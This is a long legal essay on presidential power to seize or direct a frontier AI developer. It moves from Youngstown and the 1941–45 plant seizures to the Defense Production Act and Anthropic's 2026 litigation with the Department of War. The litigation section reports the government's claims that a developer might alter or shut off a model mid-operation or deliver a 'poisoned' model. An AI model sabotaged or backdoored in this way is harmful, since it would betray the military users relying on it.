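Jackson called his three categories "somewhat over-simplified", but judges have kept using them, and presidents have both won and lost cases under them. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* traces the categories' influence from the Nixon era to the war on terror.

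In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, part of the settlement that had freed the hostages held at the American embassy. No statute expressly authorized the suspension, but Justice William Rehnquist treated Jackson's three categories as points on a spectrum and found it enough that Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A President could look for the same kind of acceptance of AI measures in statutes about technology and defense. However, Rehnquist stressed that the ruling was narrow, and he relied on a long history of claims settlements, while there is no comparable history of government takeovers of AI.

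The Court used the categories against a President in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had told state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and Chief Justice John Roberts held that the President could not turn a treaty obligation into domestic law by himself. Although the order concerned foreign relations, it was directed at American courts, so the case gives some support for considering whom a President is ordering as well as why.

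A President has also won in Jackson's weakest category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports, because only the President can recognize foreign governments and their territory. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), Roberts used Jackson's phrase "conclusive and preclusive" for the powers that Congress cannot regulate, and held that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using them.

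The President has some exclusive powers, and supporters of the weapon argument can say that command is one of them. They would also have to show that control over arms makers belongs exclusively to the President. In *Zivotofsky*, the Court found no power of recognition among those the Constitution gives Congress, but it would find several powers over arms.

The tariff case of February 2026 is the most recent test of a President's emergency powers over the economy. Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined its main parts (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

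The government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. That left only the question of what Congress had authorized, so Roberts did not sort the tariffs into Robert Jackson's categories. He did quote Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", in a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He also set aside the wartime cases and expressed no view on what a President could do in an actual war, so the decision does not refute a claim based on military command.

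If the claim of inherent power failed, the government would probably argue that a broadly worded statute covers a takeover. The tariff case makes that argument harder. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would require clear authorization from Congress for a power that large. Kagan and the two justices who joined her separate opinion reached the same result in that case through an ordinary reading of the statute. Kavanaugh counted six justices, including himself, who would not apply the clear authorization requirement in foreign affairs, so its reach in national security cases is unsettled.

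Gorsuch's concurrence contains the passage most useful to the government. He wrote that the requirement does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers, and may have less force when those powers overlap with Congress's. His first example of overlap was the military, where Congress has the power to raise and regulate armies and the President commands them. A government lawyer could therefore ask a court to read a defense statute generously because the President has military powers of his own. But an overlap also means that Congress has power over the subject, which defeats the claim that the President's command over AI developers is exclusive.

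Even Kavanaugh, who would have upheld the tariffs, accepted that Congress can write narrow statutes on war and foreign policy and that courts will enforce them. He cited *Hamdan* as an example. Because Congress controls the money, he wrote, it "holds the cards." Justices Thomas and Alito joined his dissent.

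## How presidents took control of arms makers and the atomic bomb

If the President's command over weapons extends to the companies that make them, it should have mattered most for bombers and atomic bombs, which are clearly weapons in a way that a frontier model may not be. Franklin Roosevelt came closest to acting on such a power in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War.

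### The seizure of North American Aviation

North American Aviation built bombers and training aircraft for the Army at Inglewood, California. On 5 June 1941 a local branch of the United Automobile Workers struck for higher pay, although the union had agreed to keep working while a federal board tried to mediate. The national union's leaders condemned the strike and blamed it on Communists. Germany had not yet attacked the Soviet Union, and the Communist Party still opposed American aid to Britain.

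On 9 June Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8773, directing the Secretary of War to take over and operate the plant. About 2,500 soldiers with fixed bayonets cleared the pickets. Like Truman eleven years later, Roosevelt named no statute. He relied on the Constitution and laws in general, on his position as Commander in Chief, and on the "unlimited national emergency" he had proclaimed in May. The Army gave the plant back on 2 July.

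This is the best precedent for the modern claim. The product was plainly a weapon, Congress had not declared war, and the President put the Army in charge of a private manufacturer by his own order, which nobody challenged in court.

Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, defended the order the same day, saying it rested on "the aggregate of the Presidential powers" that came from the Constitution and acts of Congress. Congress had passed laws to equip a larger army and navy and to supply Britain under the Lend-Lease program, and the President had a duty to see those laws carried out. Jackson also compared the strike to an insurrection. His argument started from programs that Congress had already enacted, and he did not claim that aircraft factories come under the Commander in Chief because aircraft are weapons. Chief Justice Vinson also started from enacted programs in his 1952 dissent,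 where he quoted Jackson's 1941 statement.

By then Jackson was on the Court and voting against Truman, and in a footnote to his concurrence in the steel case he listed the differences between the two seizures. North American had binding contracts to supply the government directly. The plant contained machinery, materials and unfinished goods that belonged to the government, and pickets were keeping workers away from them by force. The owners admitted that they had lost control of the situation, and they responded to the seizure with "acquiescence, amounting to all but consent." National labor leaders approved of it. The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 had also authorized the seizure of plants that refused compulsory government orders, so Jackson thought Roosevelt had acted consistently with Congress's policy. In any case, he wrote, "I should not bind present judicial judgment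 by earlier partisan advocacy."

Some of these distinctions are weaker than others. The 1940 Act applied when a manufacturer refused an order, and North American had not refused one, so the Act did not really authorize Roosevelt's seizure. Truman could have pointed to a similar statute. A defender of presidential power can fairly say that Jackson was explaining away his own earlier advocacy.

The points about property and consent are stronger. Suppose an AI developer's servers hold a model that the Pentagon paid for and trained on secret data. If strikers or hackers kept the government from its own model, the President could make a decent case for sending someone in to secure it. His case would be much weaker if the developer had paid for the model. North American's owners also more or less agreed to the seizure, whereas a takeover of an AI developer is by definition against its will.

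### Two more seizures in 1941, and one in 1918

Roosevelt made two more seizures before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in both the owners had caused more of the trouble. The Federal Shipbuilding and Drydock Company, a U.S. Steel subsidiary, built warships at Kearny, New Jersey. Its workers struck after it rejected the mediation board's recommendation that union members be required to keep up their membership. The company offered the yard to the Navy rather than accept the terms, and the Navy ran it from August 1941 until January 1942.

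Air Associates, a much smaller company, made aircraft parts at Bendix, New Jersey. Its management resisted the board's terms for taking back strikers, and at the end of October Roosevelt sent in the Army. The Army returned the plant in late December, after the company had replaced its president. Of the 1941 cases, this was probably the closest to a hostile takeover of an arms maker. But the plant was small, the occupation lasted two months, and no court ruled on it.

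Those are the three seizures that Justice Frankfurter thought comparable to Truman's. He counted twelve seizures by Roosevelt before Congress passed a general wartime seizure law in 1943, then set aside three that existing statutes authorized and six that came after Congress declared war. He did not say whether the remaining three were lawful.

In 1918, during the First World War, the War Department took over the Springfield, Massachusetts, factory of the revolver maker Smith & Wesson after the company refused to accept a National War Labor Board ruling in a dispute over its workers' right to join a union. The government acted under the National Defense Act of 1916, in which Congress had authorized compulsory orders in wartime and the seizure of arms plants that refused them. President Wilson therefore did not need to argue that his power as Commander in Chief allowed him to take the factory.

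### The War Labor Disputes Act

In the spring of 1943 coal strikes led Roosevelt to seize the mines, and Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act. The act let the President take over any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce things the war effort required or could use. He first had to investigate and then proclaim that a labor disturbance had interrupted the work and would unduly delay the war effort. He had to return the property within 60 days after production recovered, and his power to seize more property would end when the fighting did.

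Roosevelt vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him the same day. He wrote that he would have signed it if it had contained only the first seven sections, which included the seizure power. He objected to other sections, especially a procedure for strike votes that he thought would encourage strikes. He had been seizing plants on his own authority for two years, and was evidently willing to accept a statute that let him do so, even with conditions.

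A supporter of inherent presidential power would say that Roosevelt acted first and that Congress confirmed a power he already had. But Congress also limited when he could take a plant and how long he could keep it. Those limits would have been pointless if the President could ignore them whenever the plant made arms.

### Ken-Rad and Montgomery Ward

Two district courts soon considered how far the seizure power went. Ken-Rad, a company in Owensboro, Kentucky, made radio tubes for the armed forces. It refused to pay a wage increase that the War Labor Board had ordered, and its workers struck. Roosevelt had the Army seize the plant in April 1944, and the company sued the officer in charge.

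In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp. v. Badt* (1944), Judge Shackelford Miller upheld the seizure under the 1943 Act and also accepted that the Constitution gave the President the power to make it in wartime. The constitutional finding is about the strongest support in the case law for the weapon argument, since Miller applied it to a private manufacturer of military equipment inside the United States. But he was a single district judge ruling during a declared war, and he did not need the finding because the statute was enough to uphold the seizure.

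Montgomery Ward sold clothes, tools and farm equipment by mail order and in department stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested the War Labor Board and refused to follow its orders on union membership. The government first seized the company's Chicago property in April 1944, and two soldiers carried Avery out in his chair. Attorney General Francis Biddle told a court in Chicago that no business or property was immune from a presidential order. In December, Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over Ward's facilities in seven cities.

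Judge Philip Sullivan ruled against the government in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* in January 1945. He held that the Act covered production and that selling goods to the public was not production. He also rejected the argument that the President could take the stores under his constitutional powers. The court of appeals reversed him two to one, reading "production" broadly enough to include Ward's business, and did not decide the constitutional question. The Army had returned the stores by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the Court set the judgment aside because the case was moot.

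Ken-Rad and Ward's defied the same board during the same war, but Ken-Rad made a military product and Ward's sold mostly to civilians. A frontier developer resembles both, since its models can help plan air strikes, as Ken-Rad's tubes could go into military radios, but its customers are much more like Ward's. The Ward's case also shows a risk in the weapon argument. The government had to stretch a wartime statute to cover a department store, and if officials may take whatever is useful to a war effort, it is hard to name a large business that they may not take.

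Owners could claim compensation even for a lawful seizure. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for about five and a half months in 1943 and left its managers to run it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and made the government pay for losses its wage orders had caused. A President who took over an AI developer would therefore probably leave the government with a large debt that only Congress could provide the money to pay.

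### The Manhattan Project

People who call for government control of AI most often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. It was the most powerful weapon yet made, and the President began the work in great secrecy. Surely no other time gave the Commander in Chief a stronger reason to take what he needed from industry.

Roosevelt approved the full program in June 1942, and that September the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. Groves contracted with DuPont to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, with Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman to run uranium plants in Tennessee, and with the University of California to manage the laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont's directors were reluctant, partly because critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. They agreed to take the job for costs plus a one-dollar fee, and insisted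 on leaving atomic work after the war. The Army also bought its first large supply of uranium ore, more than a thousand tons that a Belgian mining executive had stored on Staten Island.

The project also depended on acts of Congress. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the President free government departments from the usual rules on contracts. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 made it easier to condemn land, and the Army used such powers to remove families from their farms at Hanford. Groves obtained scarce materials with priority ratings, which put his orders ahead of others. The Defense Production Act gives defense orders similar priority now. Congress also appropriated nearly $2 billion for the project by the end of 1945.

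Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, because the Army hid the project in broadly worded accounts. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush told the leaders of the House only in February 1944. The project is therefore a weaker example of democratic consent than it appears from the list of statutes. A President could reasonably cite it for the power to start a secret weapons program with money that Congress had voted in general terms. He could try to build his own frontier model the same way, by hiring companies and building data centers. But the project is not a precedent for taking an unwilling company's invention, and judging by its contracts, Groves could get remarkable cooperation without doing so.

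### The government monopoly of 1946

After the war, Congress argued for months about who should control atomic energy. A bill the War Department supported would have allowed military officers to run the program. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against that bill, and Congress instead passed one from Senator Brien McMahon. President Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

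The Act created a stricter government monopoly than almost anyone now proposes for AI. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. Nobody could patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons, and secrecy rules covered both government and privately discovered information about those weapons. People whose property or patents the government took had a right to compensation.

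Control went to a commission of five civilians, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The President could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Congress gave the President a central role in the atomic program, but it defined that role by statute and put weapons production under civilian rather than military control.

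Congress also restricted the President's power to share atomic information with other countries. Roosevelt had made secret agreements with Winston Churchill to share atomic work with Britain, and most members of Congress knew nothing about them. The 1946 Act prohibited sharing most of this information with any foreign country, and cooperation largely stopped. Truman signed the Act and followed it, although he would have had a strong reason to object if the Commander in Chief had exclusive control over the development of the country's most important weapon.

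The nuclear precedent therefore gives good support to the view that a dangerous technology can belong under public control. The United States nationalized atomic technology and kept private contractors running many of the plants, which answers the objection that nationalization would be un-American or unworkable. But Congress established that control by statute after long public argument, and the government already owned almost everything involved. Private investors paid for today's frontier models, so a similar law for AI would have to take far more from private owners and compensate them for it.

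### Who held the bombs

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission made and kept the bombs, so the armed forces would have to collect them before using them. Military leaders thought this was dangerous because a war might not leave time for a transfer and crews needed to practice with the weapons. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody.

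David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, opposed the change. He wrote in his journal that Truman said at the meeting that the bomb was not really a military weapon and that "we have got to treat this differently from rifles and cannon." Truman decided that the Commission would keep the bombs. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine complete weapons to the Air Force. Presidents transferred more of the stockpile over the following years, and by the late 1960s the armed forces had custody of almost all finished weapons.

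The President decided who held the bombs, and the Act expressly let him direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the military. The dispute was between two parts of the executive branch over weapons the government already owned, and it never involved taking anything from a private owner. These facts weaken the argument, which a supporter of presidential control might make, that the President's sole power to decide proves his command.

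The dispute also shows that, even with the atomic bomb, the agency that developed the weapon and the force that would use it were separate for years, while the President remained in command throughout. He could order a nuclear attack without putting the military in charge of making plutonium. By the same reasoning, a President could have complete command over how the military uses an AI model without running the company that trained it.

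### Private reactors after 1954

By the early 1950s, companies wanted to generate electricity from nuclear power, and the Eisenhower administration wanted to encourage them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under a license. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years, until Congress let companies own the fuel too. The government kept control of atomic weapons. Contractors still operate the weapons laboratories and plants, but the government owns them and the Department of Energy supervises the work.

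A reactor company is in some ways a better comparison for a frontier developer than a bomb factory is. It is a private business that sells a civilian product, but its technology and fuel have military importance. Section 108 of the 1954 Act, which is still in force, lets the government suspend licenses, take back nuclear material, and enter a plant and order its operation, but only when Congress has declared a war or a national emergency. The government must also pay for the damage.

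This makes the comparison with nuclear technology awkward for the weapon argument. A President may not use section 108 by declaring an emergency himself, even for a plant full of nuclear fuel. Someone who thinks frontier models are as dangerous as nuclear materials could reasonably ask Congress for an AI equivalent of section 108. But it would be strange if the President already had broader power over a software company than Congress gave him over a reactor.

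### Compulsory orders and plant seizures today

A President who wanted to take over a company today could look to several statutes. The first two in the table descend directly from the arms-plant laws of 1916 and 1940. The second, formerly section 2538 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, is now section 4882.

| Law | When the President can use it | Can officials take over the plant? | Does it expire? |
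|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 (1948) | When national security requires prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program | Yes, if the company fails to fill a compulsory order | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | In time of war or when war is imminent | Yes, if the company refuses a compulsory order or a reasonable price | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | When he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense | No | Yes, unless Congress renews it |
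| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | When Congress has declared a war or national emergency | Yes, for licensed nuclear plants | No |

Truman passed over section 3816 in 1952, when it was section 18 of the Selective Service Act. Even without a war, it lets the President place an order with anyone whose plant, mine "or other facility" can produce the goods, and the company must put that order ahead of its other work. If the company fails to deliver on time or in the right quality, he can take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it. The owner has a right to fair compensation, and a willful refusal is punishable by up to three years in prison. Congress was worried enough about steel to add a subsection on dividing up steel production for military orders.

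This power looks better suited to a missile factory than to a frontier developer. Congress wrote it in 1948, when nobody sold software, to cover "articles or materials". Government lawyers could argue that a file of model weights is an article. The developer could reply that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists software separately from commodities. The government could probably meet the "exclusively" requirement more easily, because the copy that the Pentagon orders would be for the Pentagon alone, even though the commercial model has many users.

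Taking an AI developer's facility might also accomplish less than taking Smith & Wesson's would have. Developers rent much of their computing power, so a cloud company may own the data center that runs a model. Section 3816 lets officials take a facility of the company that failed to fill the order, but it does not clearly let them take one that belongs to that company's cloud provider. It also does not let them order the staff to stay.

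Section 4882 applies in fewer circumstances but covers more plants. The President can use it only when the country is at war or war is imminent, and a court might have to decide whether fighting without a declaration of war by Congress qualifies. He can order products that a company usually makes or can make. If the company refuses, he can take any plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces, or that the Secretary could readily convert to making them.

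Calling a model a weapon adds little to the President's power under section 4882, the statute Congress wrote specifically for arms makers. If a model counted as "arms", the place where a company trained it could be an arms plant under that section. But the government could make nearly the same case by calling the model a necessary supply, as it could for boots or diesel fuel. Either way, the President has to place an order and be refused before he can take anything.

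### The Defense Production Act

The government would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against an AI developer in February 2026. The act now has three active parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the President put defense orders first and allocate materials and services. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to gather information.

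As passed in 1950, the Act also let the President requisition equipment and materials and condemn property for defense. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* mentions that several of the original sections soon expired. The requisition power was among them, and Congress let it end in 1953. Letting a power expire is weaker evidence of Congress's wishes than voting against it, but the President no longer has the statutory power to take property under this Act.

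*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power in Title I. The first lets officials put a priority rating on an order, which the company must then fill before its other orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software and computer services. If computing power for a frontier model were short, the company would have to run a rated military request before a bank's or a student's.

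The other power lets the President require a company to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to divide copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers. The former military appeals judge James Baker, whose work Rozenshtein relies on, found that officials had barely used it since then. The language of the allocation power is very broad, but courts have said little about what it means.

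The law is especially uncertain when the government wants something the company does not already sell. Some agencies have taken the view that they can compel a company to make a new product. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise.

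So the strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded, though neither side could be confident of winning. If officials wanted the same model with fewer contractual restrictions on its use, they could say they were only changing the terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors them. The developer would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells. If officials wanted the company to retrain the model without its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product. Officials could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the company could cite the Supreme Court's recent reluctance to find large powers in vague statutes, and it might also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment.

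To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs in any other way without serious disruption to civilian supply. These findings make sense for copper, because a ton used in shells cannot also be used in telephone wire. A model's weights can be copied without being used up, but the computing power to run the model can be scarce, so the law of allocation fits data centers better than it fits the models themselves.

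Title I gives officials no power to seize a company or replace its managers. Congress also excluded contracts of employment from the priority power, so officials could not use it to make a researcher keep working for a developer. Under Section 4514, officials may not use Title I to make a private person help produce chemical or biological weapons unless the President, or someone he has personally designated, authorizes it. Congress would hardly have needed to specify who may approve such an order if the Commander in Chief already controlled everyone who could make a weapon.

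### A short renewal in September 2026

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act, and recently it has done so for a few months at a time. Most of the act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, which Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* calls a significant event for defense suppliers. In November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense law then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the report's updated edition (2026).

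A stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, kept the Defense Production Act from lapsing again that September by moving its expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that at the start of December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March. The September law needed a separate clause to extend the Act, so a new spending law would not extend it automatically.

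A longer renewal might come with tighter limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the DPA to 2031. It would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Representative Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defense bill. The President can declare a national emergency himself, so the emergency requirement might not stop a determined one for long.

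Recent Presidents have often used the Act to pay companies rather than give them orders. In the autumn of 2026, Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Title III also seems to have been the basis for the Pentagon's deal with the mining company MP Materials, which gave the government shares and rights to shares worth 15 percent of the company. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts such deals with Truman's seizure because the companies agreed to them, at least formally.

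A President could try to gain influence over a frontier developer in the same way. The company might agree only because it feared losing contracts or licenses, but its consent would make a lawsuit unlikely. But the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress before it acquires a corporation that will act as a government agency. The President could perhaps buy a minority share under Title III, but turning the whole developer into a public body would require a new law.

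### Statutes as a source of power and a limit on it

These laws give the President considerable power over a frontier developer if he follows them. He could place a priority order for a model under the Defense Production Act, or order a military version under section 3816 and, if the developer refused, ask a court to uphold the seizure of its facilities. He would then be in the first of Jackson's three categories. The developer could still dispute the price or the meaning of "articles", but it would have a much harder time arguing that the seizure was unconstitutional.

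A modern President would weaken his case by ignoring the same statutes, just as Truman's failure to use section 18 helped lose him Justice Clark's vote. A court would ask why the President had not placed an order first. Calling the model a weapon would not easily excuse him, because Congress wrote the seizure laws for weapons.

His best answer might be that these old laws don't fit software, so Congress has said nothing about taking over an AI developer. Under Clark's approach, the President has some room to act in a grave emergency when Congress is silent. A developer that persuades a court that model weights are not "articles" avoids section 3816, but it also helps the President argue that Congress has left the subject open. If government lawyers argue instead that the statutes cover AI, they can claim the powers those statutes grant but must also accept their conditions.

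The developer could argue that Congress chose the limits deliberately. Congress has legislated on arms plants, reactors, scarce materials and compelled work on biological weapons, and each time it specified when the government may step in. Justice Frankfurter would probably have found that persuasive. The argument is weaker for AI than it was for steel because Congress debated and rejected a general power to seize strikebound plants in 1947, but has not held a comparable vote on frontier AI developers.

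## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the courts

Presidential power over a frontier developer came closest to a real test in 2026, when the Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over how the department could use the company's model, Claude. Officials first threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, then tried to stop anyone who worked with the military from dealing with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

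Both sides in the dispute often conflated three government powers. The government can choose what the armed forces buy. It can try to dictate how they may use a tool they have bought, whatever the seller's terms. It can also try to direct the developer by telling it what to build or whom to serve, and only this third power amounts to a takeover.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. The department could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans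 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

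In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two. He told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

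Michael later gave an example of what worried him. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a military customer would understandably dislike it, because an officer might have only minutes to respond to an attack and wouldn't want to spend them asking a software company for permission.

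### The threats and the President's post

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

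Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Hegseth's threat to compel the company relied on a statute. He never carried out the threat, so no court decided whether the Act would have allowed it.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Department the access it wanted. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request.

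President Trump responded on Truth Social the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline. He wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights its wars, and that the decision "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. He said that if the company did not help during that time, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences.

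This is as close as Trump came to claiming command over a frontier developer, but the claim was narrower than it sounds. He reserved for himself the decision of how the military fights, which Amodei had just conceded. His threat to make Anthropic comply went further, because it could have meant forcing a company to keep serving a customer that had banned it. Trump gave no legal basis for that, and nobody had to find one because Amodei had already offered to help with the changeover.

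Hegseth posted his own order about an hour later. He directed his Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months. According to Lin's March ruling, published online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the ban on commercial dealings would have meant that a firm using Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor.

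On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had acted under two statutes, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to decisions under it. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one before Lin in California.

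### What Anthropic won in California

Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The Department had worked under the two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk, and it acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance". Michael complained in a four-page memorandum, the government's only written analysis of the risk, that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers replied that the Department would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise, since Michael had kept negotiating in private while Trump and Hegseth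 denounced the company in public.

Part of Lin's reasoning concerns the difference between buying and directing. Courts let the government restrict speech more when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that the government had gone beyond a customer's role because Hegseth had also told other private companies not to deal with Anthropic, which she called an exercise of sovereign rather than contractual power.

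Anthropic also won on due process, because the government had acted without giving it notice of the case against it or a chance to answer. Lin also ruled that the designation violated section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had been arguing openly about a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The Department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

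The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it could not access a model after delivery. Each new version replaced the old one only after the Department had tested and approved it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future, while conceding that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's.

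Anthropic lost one important claim, that Trump's order to all federal agencies violated the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Lin applied the legal test from the steel case. Anthropic had cited only Congress's control of federal spending and, in passing, four contracting statutes. It had not claimed a breach of any particular procurement law. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court had held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin concluded that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority" he had to issue the order.

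Trump's order survived a challenge based on the steel case even though it named no statute, which is a narrow success for supporters of presidential power. The order told federal agencies what to stop using, and supervising agencies is ordinary work for a President, whereas Truman's order took control of private mills. Lin did not say what Trump's background authority was, only that Anthropic had failed to prove he lacked it. She also ruled that most of the agencies that carried out his order had acted unlawfully, because the order was retaliatory and they had denied Anthropic due process.

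### The wartime order of 8 April

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation, made under section 4713, until the court could rule. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao issued the order on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The judges compared the harm each side would suffer while the case went on, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They thought Anthropic's losses were mainly financial, while suspending the designation would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a significant armed conflict. They did not want to manage "how, and through whom," the Department obtained its AI, and they said they would not lightly override its judgment on national security.

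In this order, the judges were protecting the military's freedom to drop a supplier. A government lawyer defending a takeover would certainly quote the order, but a court can easily let the military drop a supplier without letting it hold on to one that wants to leave.

The judges also asked the lawyers to address whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Department had taken specific procurement actions against Anthropic, and whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. They did not ask about the President's powers as Commander in Chief.

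### The dispute over "manipulate"

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao seemed inclined to accept that Claude was risky simply because nobody could fully predict it. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

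The outcome turned largely on the wording of the statute, which differs from the one in California.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
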